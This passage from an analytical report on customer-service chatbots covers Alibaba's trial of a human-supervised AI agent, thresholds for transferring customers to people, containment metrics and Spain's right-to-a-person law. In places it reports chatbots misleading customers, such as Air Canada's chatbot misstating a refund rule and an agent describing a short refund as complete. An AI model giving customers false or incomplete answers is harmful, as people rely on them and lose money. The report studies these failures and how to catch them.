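Limits on what a chatbot may grant would not have prevented either error, because neither chatbot granted anything. Air Canada's employees controlled the refund and refused it, but the airline still lost the case. To help in a case like Moffatt's, a limit has to cover promises as well as payments. For example, a company could bar the chatbot from stating a deadline, a price or a condition for a refund except by quoting the policy.

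Alerts depend on somebody noticing that an answer is odd. At Cursor, users noticed and complained publicly on Reddit. A company could get the same warning privately by counting support tickets about a single symptom, or replies that cite a rule missing from its help pages. An Air Canada customer would learn of the error only when the airline refused the claim, perhaps weeks after the flight. The employees who refuse refunds are better placed to alert the company there, if they have a way to report claims that cite the chatbot.

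Whether approval is worth its cost depends heavily on the subject of the reply. For the invented company that lost 50 on each wrong reply, review broke even at an error rate of 1.99%. If a wrong reply costs 650, about the size of Moffatt's damages, and the other figures stay the same, the break-even rate falls to about 0.15%. A company could therefore sensibly review replies about refund rights but not those about opening hours. However, if only one misled customer in ten pursues a claim, the company's average loss per wrong reply falls to 65 and the break-even rate rises to about 1.5%. The company then has much less reason to prevent these errors, even though customers lose just as much.

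### Decisions that need a person

It makes sense for a person to approve the wording of statements that could bind the company, and to check it again whenever the policy changes. At Air Canada, somebody needed to compare the chatbot's answer with the web page. If the answer was scripted, one comparison would have protected every customer who asked.

A person has to decide each exception to policy, because approved text can't settle it. An airline might reasonably refund a grieving passenger who overlooked the rule, but somebody has to weigh the circumstances and the precedent a refund would set. A chatbot can collect the documents and pass on the request. It shouldn't predict the outcome, because a customer may rely on the prediction when booking.

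Large refunds also justify human approval, and a company can work out roughly where to set the limit. Suppose that 1% of the refunds an AI agent wants to pay are wrong, that a reviewer catches 60% of those, and that each review costs 0.50. Review then pays for itself on refunds above about 83, ignoring correct refunds that the reviewer wrongly stops. The payment software should enforce the limit, because a language model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. It should also cap the total per customer, or repeated small refunds will get around the limit. These limits don't help customers whom the AI wrongly refuses, so somebody should also review a sample of refusals.

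The argument for requiring human approval is also strong for account closures, although neither case involved one. The customer may lose purchases, records and the usual means of complaining all at once. If waiting would let fraud continue, the AI could freeze the account temporarily and a person could decide soon afterwards whether to close it.

The hardest errors to deal with are those the customer can't detect. Offering a person on request does not help a customer who believes a false answer. Moffatt used the chatbot and spoke to an Air Canada employee on the same day, but asked the employee about the size of the discount because the refund rule seemed settled. Some Cursor users believed "Sam" and cancelled. A system that transfers customers when they ask for a person or seem frustrated would have had no reason to transfer Moffatt, and the chat would have counted towards the containment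 rate. The company has to look for such errors itself, by testing the chatbot and having someone compare a random sample of its answers with the actual policy, including answers that drew no complaint.

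## Alibaba's field trial of AI agents under human supervision

A person who supervises a chatbot can step in before the customer knows anything is wrong. Alibaba tested this kind of supervision in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba chose at random which workers would supervise an AI agent, so the trial is much better evidence of what happens when AI answers customers directly than Klarna's announcements are.

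### The AI agent and its supervisors

Taobao's customer service workers are remote freelancers paid per chat. Before the trial, a rule-based chatbot took every inquiry first, and a worker handled those it couldn't resolve. Workers followed decision trees that gave the replies and actions for common problems. In May 2024 Alibaba introduced an AI agent, built on a large language model, that could do some of this work alone. The agent identified the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked questions, and followed the same procedures as the workers.

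Alibaba classed a chat as AI-eligible if it concerned a standardised problem that the agent should be able to resolve. Only 5.8% of the chats in the study were AI-eligible, and more than half of those the agent took on were about payments. The 5.8% share isn't comparable with the two-thirds that Klarna reported, because Taobao's older chatbot had already dealt with many of the easiest inquiries.

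A designated worker watched each AI-eligible chat on a separate screen and was responsible for its completion. By default, the agent's replies went out without the worker's approval. Workers had about three chats open at once and couldn't read everything the agent wrote, so two algorithms also monitored its chats. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions. The other checked whether the customer's request had changed or moved outside the standard categories. If either detected a high risk of failure, the software handed the chat to the worker, who finished it. Workers could also take over without an alert.

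In an example from the paper's appendix, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. This was accurate for the refund the customer had requested, but it didn't explain the missing 55. After the escalation, a worker found that the request had left out a service fee and refunded the difference.

### How the trial measured the effects

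From 15 to 31 August, Alibaba had 302 workers supervise the agent while they still handled chats that were ineligible for AI themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. The data also cover 1 to 14 August, when no worker had the agent.

The researchers averaged each worker's results by day, then compared how much the two groups changed between the first and second halves of the month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same method, called difference-in-differences, to study the software company's help desk. It controls for lasting differences between workers and for events that affected everyone on a given day.

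Random assignment makes this estimate more convincing than the one for the software company, because managers didn't choose which workers got the AI. The two groups were also very similar beforehand. Their chats lasted about 480 seconds on average, their ratings were 3.54 and 3.57 out of 5, and their seven-day retrial rates were 44% and 45%.

The trial had no group in which the agent worked without supervisors. It therefore compares supervised AI with people working alone, and can't show how much worse the agent would have done with nobody to take over.

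### Faster chats and lower ratings

| Effect of the supervised agent | AI-eligible chats | AI-ineligible chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055, not significant |
| Retrials within seven days | +2.3 points, not significant | +0.2 points, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |

AI-eligible chats became 15.5% shorter, but customers liked them less. The 15.5% is the exact percentage; the paper's duration figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when the change is small.

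The agent may also have caused more retrials. In AI-eligible chats, the retrial rate rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. These results make it hard to be confident that the agent resolved as many problems as people did.

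A rise of that size would not cancel out the time saved. If AI-eligible chats normally last about as long as the average chat, 462 seconds, the agent saved about 20 hours of chat time per 1,000 chats, while the 25 extra chats would take about 3 hours. But each extra contact probably also means that Taobao hadn't solved a customer's problem.

The overall rating hardly changed because AI-eligible chats were rare. If the effects on both kinds of chat stayed the same size, they would cancel out when AI-eligible chats made up about 18% of the total, and above that share the average rating would fall. The 18% figure is only a rough guide, since the benefit to the other chats might increase as the agent took on more work.

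### The spillover to other chats

Ratings rose for AI-ineligible chats even though the agent took no part in them. Wang and colleagues attribute this spillover to the agent taking over part of the workload, which let supervisors pay more attention to the customers they were serving themselves. The activity logs support this explanation. During an AI-ineligible chat, supervisors switched to other chats slightly less often than the control group and spent about 6 seconds less away from it (the average time away across all chats was 213 seconds). Supervisors did not have fewer chats open at once, but the agent was conducting some of them.

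The effect is large for such a small change in workload. The agent finished about a third of the AI-eligible chats alone, or roughly 2% of all chats, so it can't have freed much of anyone's time. In the hourly analysis, ratings rose by 0.058, which is about a third smaller than the daily estimate but still statistically significant. A spillover probably occurred, but its size is uncertain.

Pay may have influenced where supervisors focused. Alibaba multiplied the fee for AI-ineligible chats by a quality bonus. It paid for AI-eligible chats by volume, whether the agent or a worker resolved them, and the paper mentions no quality bonus for these. Supervisors therefore had a reason to spend spare moments on AI-ineligible chats instead of checking what the agent was writing.

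In *Generative AI in Action*, Alibaba's trial of AI drafts for human agents, top performers became more distracted when they used the drafts. They spent more time away from the customer's chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. The two trials' results may differ because the drafts gave workers something extra to read in chats they were already conducting, while the supervised agent did all the writing until someone took over.

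### Four outcomes for a supervised chat

The researchers sorted the supervised chats by how they ended. In a technical escalation, an algorithm detected a request that the AI agent couldn't handle. In an emotional escalation, an algorithm detected that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. In a human-initiated escalation, the supervisor took over before any alert. In the remaining chats, the agent finished without human help.

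The researchers estimated the effects by pairing each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar chat that a worker in the control group had handled alone. The table gives exact percentages for duration.

| Type of supervised chat | Share | Duration | Retrials | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points, not significant | −0.007, not significant |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
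| Human-initiated escalation | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points, not significant | −0.858 |

The agent's containment rate was therefore only 35%, even though Alibaba had selected these chats because the agent should be able to resolve them. All the time saved came from that 35%. Whenever a person took over, the chat lasted longer than if a person had handled it from the start, partly because the customer had already spent time with the agent.

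People repaired the technical failures well. Customers whose requests went beyond the agent's abilities waited longer, but they were about as satisfied as those who had dealt only with a person, and no more likely to come back. Better models have probably reduced these failures more than other kinds since 2024.

Emotional escalations had the worst results. Ratings fell by almost a full point, and retrials rose by 6 percentage points. But these chats were fairly rare. When each fall in ratings is weighted by the share of chats it affected, chats without any escalation account for about two-thirds of the total loss, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth.

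### Workers' effort after an emotional escalation

Workers did less for the customer after an emotional escalation. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation and 9.9 after they had chosen to take over. The researchers also had a language model score the workers' messages for qualities such as proactivity and empathy. In a sample of 500 chats, its scores agreed with those of human raters in at least 92% of cases for each quality. The model judged workers to be proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and about 57% of the others. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions after emotional escalations. Their empathy scores were about the same, so they seem to have been just as sympathetic.

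Wang and colleagues suggest that this is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe their actions won't matter. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, likewise says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that human agents put in less effort because they know how hard it is to win back an unhappy customer.

That is plausible, but the data cover only what workers did, not what they believed. Pay could also explain the result, since a worker earns the same volume-based fee for a long, angry chat as for a quick one and has little financial reason to spend extra time on it. Some customers may also have left early, which would reduce the number of messages. Finally, the comparison is only between types of escalation. Workers in the control group may also do less for customers who become angry, in which case the agent is not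 the cause.

One of the effort measures, the workers' share of exchanges, largely reflects when they joined the chat. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in chats with an emotional escalation, compared with 65% in chats with a technical escalation. The averages imply that a customer had roughly seven exchanges with the agent before an emotional escalation, and three or four before the other kinds.

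### Whether taking over early helps

The researchers conclude that timing matters most. Technical and human-initiated escalations tended to happen early, while customers were only mildly annoyed. Emotional alerts came later, after frustration had built up. Workers put in similar effort after technical and human-initiated escalations, so it seems to matter less whether the algorithm or the supervisor starts the transfer.

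Unlike the main results, this conclusion relies on comparing groups that were not randomly assigned. Alibaba randomly chose who would supervise the agent, but which of the four groups a chat belonged to depended on what happened during the chat. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message.

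The first message poorly predicts who will become angry later. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), chats that ended in an emotional escalation began at an average of 1.73, slightly calmer than technical escalations at 1.84. Some of these customers would have become angry with a human agent too, perhaps because the answer to their request was no. Most customers in the matched chats probably stayed calm, so part of the 0.928-point fall in ratings and the 6-point rise in retrials may come from the customers and their problems rather than the AI agent or the late transfer.

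Supervisors chose which chats to take over, which creates a similar difficulty. If they tended to take over chats they knew how to resolve, those chats would have had fewer retrials even if early intervention made no difference. If they instead picked the chats that were going worst, the benefit of early takeover would be larger than it appears. The chat records suggest that supervisors stepped in for both technical and emotional reasons, but Alibaba's data don't record the reason for each takeover.

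The results for human-initiated and emotional escalations differ by 0.4 points in ratings and by 9.2 percentage points in retrials. Judging by the margins of error, chance could explain the gap in ratings but is unlikely to explain the gap in retrials.

Alibaba could test early takeover directly by making the emotional alert more sensitive for a random half of the agent's chats. It would then need to compare all the chats in each half, including those that never triggered an alert. A more sensitive alert would also interrupt chats that the agent would have finished successfully, and any rule for transferring customers has to account for these interruptions.

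### Lower ratings without more retrials

The chats that the agent finished alone took about half as long, and customers were no more likely to come back, but ratings were 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is the agent's communication style, since the agent seemed to resolve problems about as often as people did.

*Generative AI in Action* supports that explanation. When people used AI drafts to write to customers, ratings rose but retrials stayed the same. Ratings may therefore depend heavily on who conducts the conversation, even when the outcome is similar. Some customers may also have rated the agent lower because they suspected it was a machine. The two trials are only loosely comparable because they covered different kinds of chats and counted retrials over different periods.

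The agent may also have solved fewer problems than the retrial rate implies. A customer who gives up doesn't come back, and so counts the same as one who is satisfied. Chats without an escalation also exclude customers whose requests became complicated or who were visibly frustrated, while the matched human chats include such customers. If the agent was as good as a person, these easier chats should have had fewer retrials than their matches, but they had about the same number.

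Only 17% of chats received a rating, so the ratings are less reliable than the retrial data, which cover every chat. Response rates were similar for supervisors and the control group, but AI-eligible chats are too few to affect those rates much. Among the matched pairs for emotional escalations, 23% of chats had a rating, compared with 15% to 17% for the other types. If unhappy customers are more likely to leave a rating, the average will exaggerate the harm. The result for emotional escalations is based on only 446 ratings, including those for the matched human chats.

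Even so, the fall in ratings for chats the agent handled alone is too large and too precisely measured to be chance. These customers did not trigger an alert, and no supervisor stepped in. A company that reviews only escalated chats would therefore miss most of the dissatisfaction that Alibaba's agent caused. To find it, the company would also have to audit chats that the agent completed.

### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

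Alibaba's supervisors watched the agent's chats and served other customers at the same time. Wang and colleagues compare this with an arrangement in which some workers only supervise the AI and others only handle chats that are ineligible for AI.

Specialists might notice frustration sooner and be more willing to step in, because they would have no customers of their own to serve. The researchers think specialists would be most useful where customers are often frustrated or late intervention is costly. But specialists could gradually become less familiar with ordinary customer problems, and they would spend much of their time with people the AI had already annoyed. According to Tuck School of Business, Lu says these workers would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

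Mixed roles keep workers in practice and allow the spillover to other chats, but a supervisor who is busy with another customer may step in too late. The researchers suggest training the monitoring algorithm to detect frustration earlier, which would help without changing anyone's job. Alibaba could also pay a quality bonus for AI-eligible chats to give supervisors an incentive to watch them.

According to the researchers, neither arrangement is better in every respect. The trial tested only mixed roles, so the advantages of specialists are a prediction. It also lasted only 17 days. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the next day, which left no comparison group for measuring slower effects such as exhaustion or loss of skill.

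The trial's numbers allow a rough estimate of the burden on specialists. The 302 supervisors received 972 emotional escalations, or about three each over the 17 days. If Alibaba had instead had specialists handle all the AI-eligible chats at a normal workload, it would have needed about 17 of them, and each would have received about three emotional escalations a day. Specialists would have had far more practice at calming customers, but also far less time away from upset ones.

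## How support systems decide when to transfer a customer to a person

At Alibaba, a worker was responsible for each chat the AI agent conducted. A company that doesn't want to pay for that has to let software decide which customers to transfer and when. If the software transfers customers too often, workers spend time on problems the AI would have solved. If it transfers them too late or not at all, customers repeat themselves, give up or leave with a wrong answer.

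A transfer system needs triggers for considering a transfer, a rule for deciding whether to make it, a queue, a record to pass on, and a person with enough authority to solve the problem. These parts depend on each other. For example, when the queue is long, it makes sense to let the AI try for longer.

### Triggers

Some triggers for a transfer are signs that the AI is likely to fail. Low AI confidence is the most direct, but it helps only if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. Repeated failure is easier to observe, because the customer repeats a request or the AI keeps asking for details without making progress.

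Systems tend to detect frustration late, as Alibaba's emotional alerts did. The chatbot's design may also make matters worse. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) found that humanlike chatbots can lower angry customers' satisfaction, their opinion of the company and their intention to buy again. The paper attributes this to the unrealistic expectations such chatbots raise. Today's models meet more of those expectations, but the finding is still a reason to transfer angry customers promptly.

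High stakes make a failure more harmful but not more likely. For example, a mistake about a frozen account does far more damage than one about opening hours.

A support system doesn't need to estimate anything to transfer a customer who raises a protected topic or asks for a person. A company might decide in advance, for example, that people will handle all account closures, however confident the AI is. A customer who asks for a person may know something about the problem that the software doesn't. Where customers have a legal right to reach a person, the company can't treat the request as just another signal, even if it is tempted to have the chatbot try once more first.

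### The threshold

For the other triggers, the company has to decide how likely a failure must be before a transfer is worthwhile. Suppose, as an invented example, that an unresolved contact costs the company 20 in repeat contacts and lost business, and that handling by a person costs 5. People fail in 10% of cases, so their failures cost 2 on average. A transfer therefore costs 7. If *p* is the AI's chance of failure, leaving the customer with the AI costs 20*p* on average, ignoring the small cost of running it. A transfer pays when

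$$20p > 5 + 2, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 35\%$$

If waiting adds 4 to the cost of a transfer at peak load, the total cost is 11 and the threshold for transferring a customer rises to a 55% chance that the AI will fail. A customer whose problem gives the AI a 45% chance of failure should therefore reach a person when the load is low but stay with the AI at peak load.

More generally, let *L* be the cost of an unresolved contact, *f* the person's chance of failure, *c* the cost of handling and *w* the cost of waiting. The threshold is

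$$p^* = f + \frac{c + w}{L}$$

This is Chow's rule adjusted for a queue and for human error. If an unresolved contact costs 200 instead of 20, the off-peak threshold falls from 35% to 12.5%. As the stakes rise further, the threshold approaches the person's failure rate of 10%. A high-stakes trigger should therefore lower the threshold, but it needn't force a transfer when the AI is more reliable than the person who would take over.

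Two companies could use the same AI and both be right to transfer very different shares of their customers. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, point out that the best referral rate depends on the cost of failure and on how the complexity of customers' needs is distributed.

The 35% threshold assumes that a failure by the AI leaves the problem unresolved. If the software can recognise a failed attempt, it can still transfer the customer afterwards. Suppose one more attempt adds 1 in time and annoyance for the customer. A successful attempt avoids a transfer, which saves 7, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 1/7, or about 14%. If the customer is already annoyed and another attempt adds 4, the chance of success has to be above 57%.

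It can therefore be reasonable for an AI system to try something that will probably fail, as long as it tries early and the failure will be obvious. This doesn't apply to failures that nobody notices during the chat, like the Air Canada chatbot's answer about refunds.

### Gatekeepers and queues

In research on service operations, a gatekeeper is a worker who tries to solve a customer's problem and may refer it to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses each problem and is less likely to solve the more complex ones. In this model, the firm's best referral rate depends on the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist.

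Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, add congestion to this kind of model. In their model, an agent works through an ordered list of solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After each failure, the agent can try the next solution or transfer the customer in one of two ways. In a warm transfer, the agent stays with the customer until an expert is free and explains the problem. In a cold transfer, the agent puts the customer in the expert's queue, which saves the agent's time but takes more of the expert's.

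Busy periods can justify either more transfers or fewer, depending on whether the agent or the experts are busy. If no expert is free, the agent has more reason to keep trying instead of attempting a warm transfer. A cold transfer becomes more attractive when another customer is waiting, because it lets the agent start on the next problem.

A chatbot can serve a virtually unlimited number of customers, so customers only have to queue for the experts. It could also stay with a customer at almost no cost until a person is free, which removes the main argument for cold transfers. Yet according to Dada and colleagues, chatbots typically make cold transfers, and the customer has to start again. Customers in their survey preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer. Current language models can summarise the conversation for the person taking over, so there is less technical reason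 to make customers repeat everything.

The queue also depends on the threshold. If a company raises its threshold from 35% to 55% at peak load, fewer customers join the queue and the wait gets shorter. The waiting cost may then fall below the 4 that justified the change. The company has to find a threshold that fits the wait it produces, and probably adjust it during the day.

### Why customers may resent a chatbot that saves time

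A chatbot can shorten the average contact while making most contacts longer. Suppose customers wait 8 minutes to reach a person and then talk for 5. If the company first makes everyone spend 3 minutes with a chatbot, and it solves the problem for 40% of them, the average falls from 13 minutes to 10.8. But the other 60% spend 16 minutes, 3 more than before.

The 40% in this example is close to what customers reported in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025), which surveyed 400 people. Chatbots had resolved between 34% and 42% of requests, compared with about 79% to 87% for live agents. Over three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with at most a third of those who used a live agent. These figures are for chatbots in use by early 2025, and newer ones may resolve more.

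The researchers then ran experiments to find out what people dislike about chatbots. Participants chose repeatedly between two channels and had to sit through some of the waits they had chosen. One channel had a queue but always succeeded. The other started immediately but might fail, in which case participants faced a queue and a second stage. Someone who only wanted to minimise expected time would have picked the second channel in about half of the choices.

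In one version, Kagan and colleagues removed the uncertainty and any mention of a chatbot. Participants still picked the two-stage channel only 4.5 times out of 11, or 4.3 times when the waits were longer. Splitting the service into two stages was enough to put them off, even when they knew exactly how long it would take. Adding the risk of failure made the channel even less popular. The researchers call this reluctance gatekeeper aversion.

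The chatbot itself mattered less. Participants who were told they were choosing between a chatbot and a live agent used the chatbot significantly less, but only in the version with longer waits. When both channels offered the same process and the same chance of success, 51 of 100 participants chose the chatbot. This suggests that people would mind chatbots less if a failed chat didn't send them to the back of a queue. But the waits in the experiments lasted seconds, and participants had no real problem to solve. They also had a choice, so customers who have to use a chatbot may react more strongly.

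A company could remove the penalty in the invented example by placing customers in the queue as soon as they start talking to the chatbot. Customers whose problems the chatbot solved would leave after 3 minutes. The others would wait 5 more minutes and finish after 13, the same as without the chatbot. The average would fall to 9 minutes.

The researchers simulated a milder policy in which customers the chatbot couldn't help waited 10% less than those who went straight to the queue. Staffing costs fell because more customers were willing to try the chatbot, with a maximum saving of 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on the chatbot's success rate. In the experiments, showing average total times made the chatbot more popular when waits were longer. When waits were short, more people chose a chatbot that admitted when it had no solution than one that always suggested something.

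### Evidence-in-the-Loop

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a support system in use at a financial platform. Language models can suggest a transfer there, but fixed rules decide whether it happens. An ordinary message goes through these steps:

1. The software loads the conversation so far and cuts it to a fixed length.
2. A language model identifies the customer's intent, rewrites the question as a search query and flags any sign that the customer may need a person.
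3. The software searches the company's help articles. At the same time, it checks permitted data about the customer's situation against business rules.
4. A language model reads the results and chooses between answering, asking for more detail and handing the customer to a person.

Throughout the conversation, ordinary program code records clarifying questions and requests for a transfer. The code limits how often the AI can ask for clarification and decides whether a transfer is appropriate. If the language model flags the need for a transfer in step 2 and the record already justifies one, the software can skip the search. When the customer changes the subject, the code resets the record.

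The company doesn't publish its thresholds, so suppose it transfers customers after two requests for a person on the same subject. A customer writes that a withdrawal is stuck and asks for a person. The model flags the request, the counter goes to one, and the AI looks for an answer. If the customer asks for a person again, the counter reaches two and the code transfers the customer. But if the customer asks about account verification before repeating the request, the counter returns to zero.

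With fixed rules, the same record always leads to the same decision, staff can test or change a limit without retraining a model, and a single angry word doesn't cause a transfer. However, a count only roughly approximates the probability of failure, and it doesn't reflect the queue or the stakes unless the company sets separate limits for them.

Resetting the count is also risky, because a customer may see a stuck withdrawal and an incomplete verification as one problem and would have to start asking for a person all over again. A second counter covering the whole conversation would prevent this.

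The system as a whole seems to work well. In a test on 200 conversations, reviewers approved every turn in 86.5% of conversations with the original components, and in 92.5% after the company improved the ranking of help articles and retrained the model that makes the final choice. After launch, reviewers approved 89.5% of 1,508 sessions, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 sessions from an older system, although customers were not randomly assigned to the two systems.

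Wu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of transfers separately, so these results don't show whether the system transfers the right customers. The improvement after retraining isn't evidence that the transfer rules are good either, because the retraining used 117 pairs of better and worse decisions that were all about which article to use or whether to ask for more detail.

### What the person receives and can do

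After a transfer in this system, the support agent sees the customer's question, the relevant conversation, the AI's attempted reply, and the help articles and business rules the software found. The attempted reply is particularly useful because the agent needs to know what the company has already told the customer. In a case like Moffatt's, an agent who saw that reply could correct a false refund rule before the customer spent more money.

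When a support system transfers a customer to a person, the AI's work it passes on can include mistakes, so it is safer to show the customer's words first and label the AI's diagnosis as a suggestion.

The agents at the financial platform also mark which article would have solved the problem. The company uses these marks to train the software that ranks articles, and it records a gap when no article fits. Each transfer can therefore make later failures less likely. The threshold calculation omits this benefit, and including it would justify slightly more transfers.

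Transferring a customer to a person helps only if that person has the authority to act, for example by paying a refund. Dada and colleagues assume that the expert always resolves the request, which is reasonable only if the expert has that authority.

In the invented example, suppose agents couldn't approve exceptions and their failure rate rose from 10% to 30%. Their failures would then cost 6 on average instead of 2, raising the threshold for a transfer from 35% to 55% even with nobody waiting. The peak-time queue raised the threshold by the same amount, so giving agents more authority could do as much good as hiring enough of them to eliminate the wait.

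### Testing for both errors

A test of transfers first has to define what counts as one. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a method for turning written policies into programs, counts a reply as a transfer only if it connects the customer with a person. Under one of its programs, this can be a live transfer, a support ticket that a specialist will handle, or a message that a person will get in touch. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page doesn't count, because the customer still has to make contact and probably explain everything again.

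The policy in the test requires a transfer once a customer has made the same unresolved request three times. Rephrasing the request counts as repetition, but adding information that changes the situation does not. Across the 286 test conversations, the agent failed to make a required transfer in 69, transferred the customer too soon in 70, and acted correctly in the other 147.

One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of counting repetitions. A customer asks for a refund for a blender that never arrived. The tracking page then shows that somebody signed for it, and the customer asks for the refund twice more. Because the signature is new information, the customer has not repeated the same request three times, and the policy doesn't require a transfer. But an AI system is unlikely to settle a disputed delivery by itself, so a rule based on the probability of failure might well transfer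 this customer.

Mazza and Levi tested how well language models judge these transcripts, not how well they decide on transfers in live chats. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, was right 56% of the time when the researchers simply gave it the policy, which is little better than guessing. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort reached 89%. In the SCOPE method, a model answered separately whether a transfer was due and whether the last reply made one, and code then compared the two answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 95% with this method.

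The checker is accurate enough to help a company audit its chats, but not to replace the auditor. About half the test conversations contain an error, but errors may be much rarer in a real support system. If 20 of 1,000 chats had a transfer error and the checker was right 95% of the time on both good and bad chats, it would find 19 of the errors and raise 49 false alarms. A person would still need to read the 68 flagged chats, though that is far less work than reading all 1,000.

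τ-bench, a benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, tests the agents themselves. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent can look up orders, change them or transfer the customer to a person. In the original version, the agent passes if it leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer any required information. An agent that transfers a customer whose order it should have changed will normally fail. But when the correct action is a transfer with no change to the database, an agent that merely refuses can also pass. The overall score therefore doesn't show how often an agent transfers customers too soon or too late. For that, a company has to label both errors separately, as the SCOPE test set does.

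### Why containment rewards late transfers

The containment rate goes up whenever a customer fails to reach a person, including when the customer gives up. It also goes up if the customer calls a phone number the chatbot gave out and the company doesn't connect the call with the chat.

The table extends the invented example to 1,000 contacts. The AI has a 5% chance of failing on each of 600 contacts, a 40% chance on each of another 250 and an 80% chance on each of the remaining 150. People fail on 10% of the contacts in every group.

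| Transfer rule | Containment rate | Unresolved contacts | Cost off-peak | Cost at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer everyone | 0% | 100 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| Transfer above 35% | 60% | 70 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Transfer above 55% | 85% | 145 | 3,650 | 4,250 |
| Never transfer | 100% | 250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A manager who judged these rules by containment rate would choose never to transfer anyone, even though that leaves the most problems unresolved. Off-peak, the lowest-cost rule has a containment rate of only 60%. At peak load, the best rule has a rate of 85%, so a rise in containment can be a sensible response to a long queue. A manager can't tell from the rate alone whether it rose for this reason or because the chatbot is keeping customers from reaching a person.

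Shumsky and Pinker found that when a firm can't observe how complex each problem is or how skilled the gatekeeper is, bonuses based only on referral rates don't always produce the best result, and the firm may also need to reward the number of customers served. A contract that pays a chatbot supplier for each chat that ends without a transfer to a person is similar to a bonus for low referrals, and it gives the supplier a reason to make transfers difficult.

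Measuring how often problems are resolved corrects for much of this. The company can ask customers whether it solved their problem, or have someone check a random sample of finished chats. The share of customers who contact the company again is easier to collect, but it should include phone calls and emails as well as chats. It also misses customers who give up, so it can't replace the sample.

Counting resolved contacts gives too little weight to unnecessary transfers, because a person will usually solve an easy problem too. In the table, transferring everyone leaves fewer contacts unresolved than the 55% rule does, but costs about twice as much off-peak. A company therefore also needs to track the cost per contact, including later contacts about the same problem, and use a labelled sample to estimate the rates of missed and unnecessary transfers.

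A company can test its transfer threshold with a small experiment. It could take chats where the AI's estimated chance of failure is between 30% and 40%, transfer a random half to a person, and compare the total cost of the two groups. If the transferred chats cost less, the threshold is too high.

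## The legal right to reach a person: Spain's Law 10/2025 and the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act

A company that decides for itself when to transfer a customer to a person will tend to consider only its own costs, though the customer may lose far more. Spain has given many customers a right to reach a person on request, and in November 2026 the European Commission proposed a narrower right for the whole European Union. Both rights concern who answers the customer, whereas older EU laws regulate whether a person makes or checks certain automated decisions.

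### Whom the Spanish law covers

Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) covers companies of any size that provide certain basic services in Spain: water, gas and electricity, passenger transport, post, telecommunications and financial services. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers there if, in the previous financial year, they met any one of three conditions, which were having at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The size of the whole corporate group counts. The law would therefore cover an online shop with 40 employees and a turnover of €60 million, even if it was based abroad and outsourced its support.

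Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules of their own sectors first, and the law covers whatever those rules don't. Banks are exempt from its articles on audits and penalties because financial regulators supervise them.

A customer is someone who has bought a product, signed a contract or received a personalised offer. The definition also includes people a company signed up without their consent or kept billing after they cancelled. Someone who asks a general question before buying would not normally qualify.

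The law entered into force on 28 December 2025, according to *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026), from the Spanish business federation CAEB. The law's preamble mentions six months to adapt, but the binding provision gives twelve, so Management Solutions, a consultancy, puts the deadline at 28 December 2026.

### A person within three minutes

Article 8 forbids companies from using automated answering as their only form of customer service. A customer who gets in touch by phone or online can ask for a person at any point, including at the start, and the main menu has to offer the option. A company therefore couldn't make customers ask twice before transferring them.

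Under the Spanish rule, the person has to reply in real time and identify themselves. Mazza and Levi's test counted a support ticket as a transfer to a person, but a ticket alone would not satisfy this rule.

Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. The words "on average" make this standard ambiguous. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, and 50 wait one minute, 45 wait five minutes and five wait longer. The company fails if 95 of them must each get through in under three minutes, because only 50 do. It passes if the limit applies to the average wait of the fastest 95, which is about 2.9 minutes.

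The same standard applies separately to answering phone calls. An automated system counts as answering only if it lets the caller explain the problem and ask for a person. A company could therefore meet both standards even if a caller waits nearly three minutes for the system to answer and nearly three more for a person.

A customer dissatisfied with the agent can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same conversation. If the company can't arrange that within three minutes, it can call back the same working day. It is not allowed to hang up on customers because they have waited too long.

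Customer service must also be available during the company's business hours. For online sales, these are the hours when customers can place orders, so a shop that takes orders all night seems to need people available all night.

### Audits and penalties

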